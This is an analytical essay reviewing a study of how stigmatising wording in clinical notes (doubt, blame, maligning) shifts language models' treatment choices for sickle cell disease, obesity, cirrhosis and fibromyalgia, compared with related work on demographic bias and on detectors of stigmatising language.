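Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four stigmatised conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain but has no objective test. The team prepared 21 stigmatising changes to each note, seven each for doubt, blame and maligning. Some versions contained 1, 4 or 7 changes of a single type, and others contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 changes drawn at random from all three types. Including the neutral note, each condition had 15 versions.

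Every version appeared with 128 patient profiles, which varied the name, age, gender and race. The sickle cell patients were always Black, so for them the researchers varied sexual orientation, which the note implied by mentioning a partner. Each model therefore read 1,920 notes per condition and chose one of four treatments for each:

| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
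| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of adherence | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | All three |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of adherence | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete the forms for changes at work | All three |

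An invented example shows how the score works. After the neutral note, a model chooses the 100-point treatment for 96 of the 128 profiles and a 50-point treatment for the other 32, an average of 87.5. After a stigmatising note, its choices score 100 points for 32 profiles, 50 for 64 and 0 for 32, an average of 50. The effect of the wording is the difference between the two averages, −37.5 points.

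A lower score does not always mean worse care, because the scale gives higher scores for doing more and for agreeing to what the patient wants. The sickle cell patient is asleep but easy to rouse, and is not tolerating his oxygen mask, so a careful doctor might hesitate to give him 4 mg of hydromorphone after reading either version. The difference in scores between the versions still needs explaining.

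The researchers also had each model fill in a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes to a patient. Its ten questions, each scored from 1 to 5, include how much the clinician likes and respects the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff.

### One sentence was enough

A single stigmatising sentence significantly shifted both the models' treatment decisions and their attitudes, and more sentences shifted them further. Sentences expressing doubt reduced treatment the most, while those expressing blame worsened attitudes the most. Huang and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts in charts, and their text gives only directions and rankings.

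Treatment scores fell furthest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most affected and GLM-5 the least. Some models hardly changed their treatment for some conditions. Attitude scores fell in every model and for every condition, most sharply for sickle cell disease. Gemini's scores fell the most and Claude's the least. Huang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training methods may explain Claude's smaller drop, but they did not test this.

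The experiment has 128 profiles but only four medical cases, so it is smaller than it looks. The profiles show that the effect holds for young and old patients and for men and women. A case involving a different illness might produce a different result, and adding more names to the same four cases would not reveal that.

The experiment also had no harmlessly reworded notes for comparison. Yang and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change a model's answers, so some of the individual changes in Huang's data probably have nothing to do with stigma. But random instability would not push all nine models towards less treatment, or push them further with each added sentence.

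The attitude scores are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues conclude that stigmatising language degrades a model's "underlying computational representation of the patient", even when its treatment decision stays fair. But unlike Ahsan and Wallace, who examined Gemma's activations, they had only answers to a questionnaire, and four of its ten questions require predictions for which the note is relevant evidence. A reader who learns that a patient has been "poorly compliant" with one drug can reasonably expect him to ignore other medical advice, without disliking him.

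### Wording compared with race, gender and age

Stigmatising wording affected treatment and attitudes far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did. Huang and colleagues infer that the main source of bias in medical AI is shifting from demographic prejudice to the language of the notes. They would have had to give the same notes to older models to show a shift over time.

The comparison between wording and race was also uneven. The researchers calculated these effects across all the models' outputs, so the effect of wording includes results from notes with up to 21 rewritten phrases, while the effect of race comes from changing a word or two. Comparing one stigmatising phrase with one stated race would be fairer.

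Other recent experiments also found that stated race has little effect on some decisions. The pain study by Young and Matthews found no significant difference overall, and the few differences within a single model that remained significant after correction favoured Black patients. These small differences were weaker when only a name suggested the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that developers may have trained models to be careful when a prompt states a patient's race, although they did not test this. If they are right, a word such as "claims" could affect a model more than "Black" does because it doesn't trigger the same caution.

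Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, had three models assess 705 dental X-rays while varying the patient's race and sex in the prompt. The models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Huang also tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The labels slightly changed all three models' responses. GPT-5.4, for example, rated the treatment needed by Hispanic patients 0.052 of a step more invasive on a five-step scale. The study was large enough to detect such small effects, which Huang's four cases might easily miss.

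Omar, Soffer and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the description of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

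Some studies from 2026 still find sizeable effects. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) analysed about two million answers to 100 invented emergency cases. Models were 12.2 percentage points less likely to refer Black transgender women for mental health care than patients described neutrally, and 7.7 points less likely to refer homeless patients. In the earlier study, models made more mental health recommendations for similar groups, so the direction of the bias apparently depends on the models or the cases.

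Several differences in design, most obviously the choice of treatments, help to reconcile these results with Huang's. Omar's and Tessler's largest reported effects concern mental health care, which was not among Huang's options, so Huang's models could not have shown that bias. Huang and colleagues also did not test homelessness or transgender identity.

The amount of medical detail also matters. Tessler and colleagues found the largest effects where the diagnosis was unclear, and smaller ones where the note gave better evidence. Huang's notes are detailed and state what the patient wants, which may make a model less likely to guess from race or gender.

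Studies also measure different things. In *EQUITRIAGE*, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage scores, depending on the model. Many of these changes may cancel out, as most did in the triage study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues. Huang's measure compares the overall pattern of choices between groups, so changes that cancel out would not affect it. Some of the changed answers may also be random variation. Young and Matthews cite an audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when the same prompt was run again.

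Social facts about a patient can affect a model even without stigmatising wording. Young and Matthews also describe an emergency triage study by Jarrett and colleagues (2026), who compared the priorities that models assigned with what happened to the patients. Mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age or frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, while mentions of race, language and insurance did not. The finding on race agrees with Huang's, but the harmful changes suggest that removing stigmatising words from notes would leave some of the problem in place.

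In real hospitals, clinicians use several kinds of stigmatising language more often for Black patients, so a model that ignored stated race completely could still treat Black patients worse on average. In an invented example, a stigmatising note reduces a patient's treatment by 20 points, and 10% of Black patients and 4% of White patients have one. The average gap between the groups is then only 1.2 points. A hospital that looked only at averages by race might see no problem, although some patients of both races had lost 20 points.

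### When the facts change with the tone

Huang and colleagues write that their changes altered only the framing and left all objective clinical information identical. This is true of the vital signs and laboratory results. The published notes show that other medical information changed:

| Condition | Neutral note | Stigmatising note | Change in the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | More frequent use, and a supply that runs out |
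| Sickle cell disease | Could not get his last refill of hydroxyurea | "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" | One missed refill becomes a pattern |
| Obesity | Knee movement "limited by discomfort" | "Poor effort" when the doctor tests movement | A sign of pain becomes a lack of effort |
| Cirrhosis | Has not drunk alcohol for 18 months | "Claims" not to have drunk for 18 months | An established fact becomes an unconfirmed one |
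| Fibromyalgia | Hopes pregabalin will let him exercise | Refuses to exercise unless he gets pregabalin | A hope becomes a condition |

Any careful reader might respond to these differences. A doctor who learns that a patient often runs out of oxycodone early has reason to consider the next opioid dose more carefully. Whether a patient with alcohol-related cirrhosis has stopped drinking affects a transplant referral, and only the neutral note makes this clear. Notes with more changes also contain more unfavourable facts, so even a model with no prejudice could recommend less treatment as the number of changes rose.

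Other changes barely alter the facts. The sickle cell patient "has chosen not to receive" exchange transfusions in one version and "has refused" them in the other. In the cirrhosis notes, a patient "requesting help" with his swollen legs becomes one "insisting that we do something" about them. If changes like these reduce treatment on their own, tone clearly accounts for some of the notes' effect.

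Separating the two effects would take four versions of each sentence. For the oxycodone sentence, they might be:

| | Milder fact | More serious fact |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Sometimes takes more oxycodone than prescribed | Often takes more oxycodone than prescribed and runs out early |
| Stigmatising wording | Sometimes abuses his oxycodone | Often abuses his oxycodone and runs out early |

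Huang and colleagues in effect compared the top-left sentence with the bottom-right one. Comparing the two sentences in a column would show the effect of wording, and comparing the two in a row would show the effect of the fact. The researchers have released their notes and the models' raw answers, so someone could begin to separate the two effects by sorting the notes with a single change according to whether that change altered a fact.

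Words of doubt do not fit neatly into either row, because a reader can also infer from "claims" that the clinician who met the patient was not convinced. The reader may sensibly give that opinion some weight. It should count most where no test can settle the matter, and treatment fell furthest for fibromyalgia, the condition without a test. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that the models had fewer objective facts to rely on.

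It is reasonable for a model to trust the clinician who wrote a note, but doing so can lead to unfair treatment. A model that always accepts the doubt implied by a word like "claims" will pass on any bias that led the clinician to choose it.

### What "inherit" could mean

Huang and colleagues say that the models "inherit" human biases. This could mean that a model passes on the bias of whoever wrote the note it is given, which the experiment supports, with the reservation about facts. It could also mean that the model learned during training to respond less favourably to patients whom clinicians describe in certain ways. The experiment did not test this second meaning, which is the one that matters for tracing a bias to its source. The researchers point out that models learn from human writing, but they did not examine any training text or compare a model before and after it trained on medical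 notes.

A model's negative response to a patient described as "noncompliant" and "angry" could come from the ordinary meanings of those words, which it would have learned from novels and newspapers even without medical text. A negative response to "in our ED frequently" is more likely to come from medical text, because the phrase sounds harmless unless the reader knows that clinicians use it to hint at drug seeking.

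The experiment would have been more informative if it had included a condition with little stigma, such as a broken wrist. If "claims" and "insists" reduced treatment for that injury as much as for fibromyalgia, the models would probably be responding to doubt in general. A much larger effect for fibromyalgia would be more consistent with learned stigma, though the lack of a test for fibromyalgia could also explain it. All four of Huang's conditions are stigmatised, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers are therefore guessing when they attribute the sharp fall in attitudes towards sickle cell patients partly to stigma "internalized during model training".

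The paper also says that models "exacerbate" human bias, but it includes no human readers for comparison. A comparison should be feasible, because the sickle cell notes closely follow those that medical students and residents read in the earlier randomised experiment. Researchers would need to give models and people the same treatment options and score their answers the same way. They would also need notes about a new patient, since the original notes date from 2018 and the models' training data may have included both the notes and the published conclusion.

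### More reasoning and rewritten notes

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies, each on the model that had done worst on each condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. First, they set the models' reasoning to its highest level. This reduced the effect of stigmatising language but did not remove it, and helped less as the number of changes to the notes rose. Gemini lost nearly all of the benefit on the most heavily altered cirrhosis notes.

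The main results come from models with little or no reasoning, so they may overstate the problem for a hospital that leaves reasoning on. Chain-of-thought only partly reduced false reports of drug use when Sakib's team tried it. If the effect comes from the facts in the notes, some of it should remain with any amount of reasoning, because reasoning does not change the fact that a patient runs out of oxycodone early.

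In the second remedy, the model rewrote the stigmatising note in neutral language, then chose a treatment based on the rewritten note. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and instructed the model to preserve every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting helped less than reasoning did, and neither improved the attitude scores much. Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language even while it influences them.

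The instruction to keep the facts prevents a full recovery, so that conclusion does not follow. A model that obeys the instruction can turn "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" into "often takes more oxycodone than prescribed and runs out early". It cannot write "sometimes requires more", which would contradict the note it was given. It also cannot add that the patient missed his hydroxyurea because he had moved and could not easily reach his appointments, since the stigmatising version omits this explanation. Even a perfect editor would therefore produce a less favourable note than the neutral one, and the treatment score would probably stay lower too.

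Checking the rewritten notes would show what went wrong. If they still contained "claims" and "dramatic wincing", the models had failed to recognise the language. If the wording was neutral but the treatment scores were still low, the remaining facts would be the more likely cause.

### Why one detector scores 97.9%

*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a far weaker model than any Huang's team used, reached 97.9% accuracy on intensive care notes from the University of Wisconsin. This seems to conflict with the idea that models cannot recognise stigmatising language, but what the model had to find explains most of the conflict.

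Sethi and colleagues searched 2.08 million MIMIC-III notes for stigmatising terms about substance use, using a list based on the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's guidelines. They then used rules to discard harmless uses, such as a patient's own words in quotation marks, and an addiction specialist reviewed the unclear cases. This left 38,552 stigmatising notes, and the most common terms were "etoh abuse" (alcohol abuse) and "alcohol abuse". They counted a note with no listed term as non-stigmatising, whatever else it contained.

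By that standard, Huang's stigmatising notes on obesity and fibromyalgia would probably be classed as non-stigmatising, because they are full of "claims", "insists" and "noncompliant" but have no stigmatising terms for drug or alcohol use. The cirrhosis note would be easy to detect because it mentions "alcohol abuse". A detector can therefore score very highly on Sethi's task and still miss most of the language that influenced Huang's models.

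The 97.9% figure also comes from a sample in which half the notes were stigmatising. In the full Wisconsin collection, only 0.72% were. The published scores for the two sets make it possible to estimate how often the detector was right when it flagged a note:

| Wisconsin notes (the last three rows are estimates) | Balanced sample | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 4,144 | 288,130 |
| Stigmatising notes | 2,072 | 2,072 |
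| Stigmatising notes flagged | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| Other notes flagged by mistake | 26 | 3,600 |
| Share of flags that were right | 99% | 36% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. It wrongly flags a little over 1% of clean notes, which means few false alarms among 2,072 clean notes but thousands among 286,058. Accuracy is a poor way to measure this problem, because the detector would score nearly 99% on the full collection, while a program that never flagged anything would score more than 99%. Sethi and colleagues used macro F1, which gives equal weight to stigmatising and clean notes. Their model's score fell from 0.978 on the balanced sample to 0.759 on the full collection.

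Some of the flags counted as false alarms were probably correct, because the labels were imperfect. The addiction specialist reviewed 93 such flags from the Boston notes and found stigmatising language in 10. The fine-tuned model withdrew about half of the 93 when asked to explain them, which is a weakness in a tool that clinicians are supposed to trust.

Fine-tuning explains another part of the difference, since Huang's models were prompted but not fine-tuned. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show how much fine-tuning matters. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) had models classify short passages from New York maternity notes as stigmatising, neutral or "privileging", their word for favourable language.

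| Study | Text to judge | Models with a prompt only | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Whole notes, substance use terms | F1 0.890 with guidelines | F1 0.970 |
| Sethi and colleagues, harder cases | Notes that all contain a listed term | F1 0.690 with guidelines | F1 0.896 |
| Landi and colleagues | Passages around a listed word | F1 0.34, or 0.78 with the word pointed out | F1 0.96 |
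| Chen and colleagues | Sentences with a listed word | F1 0.858, or 0.901 with 32 examples | F1 0.931 |
| *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* | Notes, many kinds of judgemental language | Accuracy 52% to 70% | Not tested |

The result in Landi's study most relevant to Huang's is that Llama 3.3 70B's score for judging passages rose from 0.34 to 0.78 when the prompt named the word to look at. The model evidently encoded a good deal of information about which words are loaded, but did not apply it without help. Huang's rewriting prompt defined the types of stigmatising language but did not point to any words in the note, so the models may have had the same difficulty. The evidence is indirect, because Llama 3.3 is older than Huang's models and probably weaker than most of them.

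Small models can also flag too few notes or too many, depending on the prompt. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Llama 3.1 8B found 15.2% of the stigmatising notes with no examples in the prompt. With six examples, it found 94.1% but also flagged more than half of the clean notes. It wrongly flagged some medical descriptions, such as "controlled diabetes".

Fine-tuned detectors also may not work on other kinds of notes. Landi's best model scored 0.96 on the New York maternity notes but 0.66 on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries from Boston, because the same words can be used differently. For example, "difficult" could describe a delivery in the maternity notes, while in Boston it described a patient as a "difficult historian". The drop was smaller, from 0.80 to 0.71, when the model was trained on the more varied Boston notes and tested on the maternity notes. Chen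 and colleagues also report that their fine-tuned models performed less evenly across patients' sex, age and race than most of the prompted ones did.

None of these studies tested whether a detector would protect a model's treatment decisions. The obvious experiment is to have a fine-tuned detector mark the stigmatising phrases in Huang's notes, have a second model rewrite only those phrases, and then ask for a treatment. Huang and colleagues considered a separate filtering model largely impractical for hospitals. That may be true of a second large model, but GatorTron, the best detector in Landi's study, has only 345 million weights and needs little computing power. It would have to be trained on phrases that express doubt or blame, as well as on terms like "alcohol abuse".

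Sethi and colleagues suggest using a detector to alert clinicians while they are still drafting a note. Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians added stigmatising terms to AI scribes' drafts more often than they removed them, so an alert just before signing could catch some of these additions. If roughly two alerts in three were wrong, as in the Wisconsin collection, many clinicians would soon ignore them. But a clinician who did respond could ask the patient why he missed his hydroxyurea and write down the answer, which no rewriting model can do.
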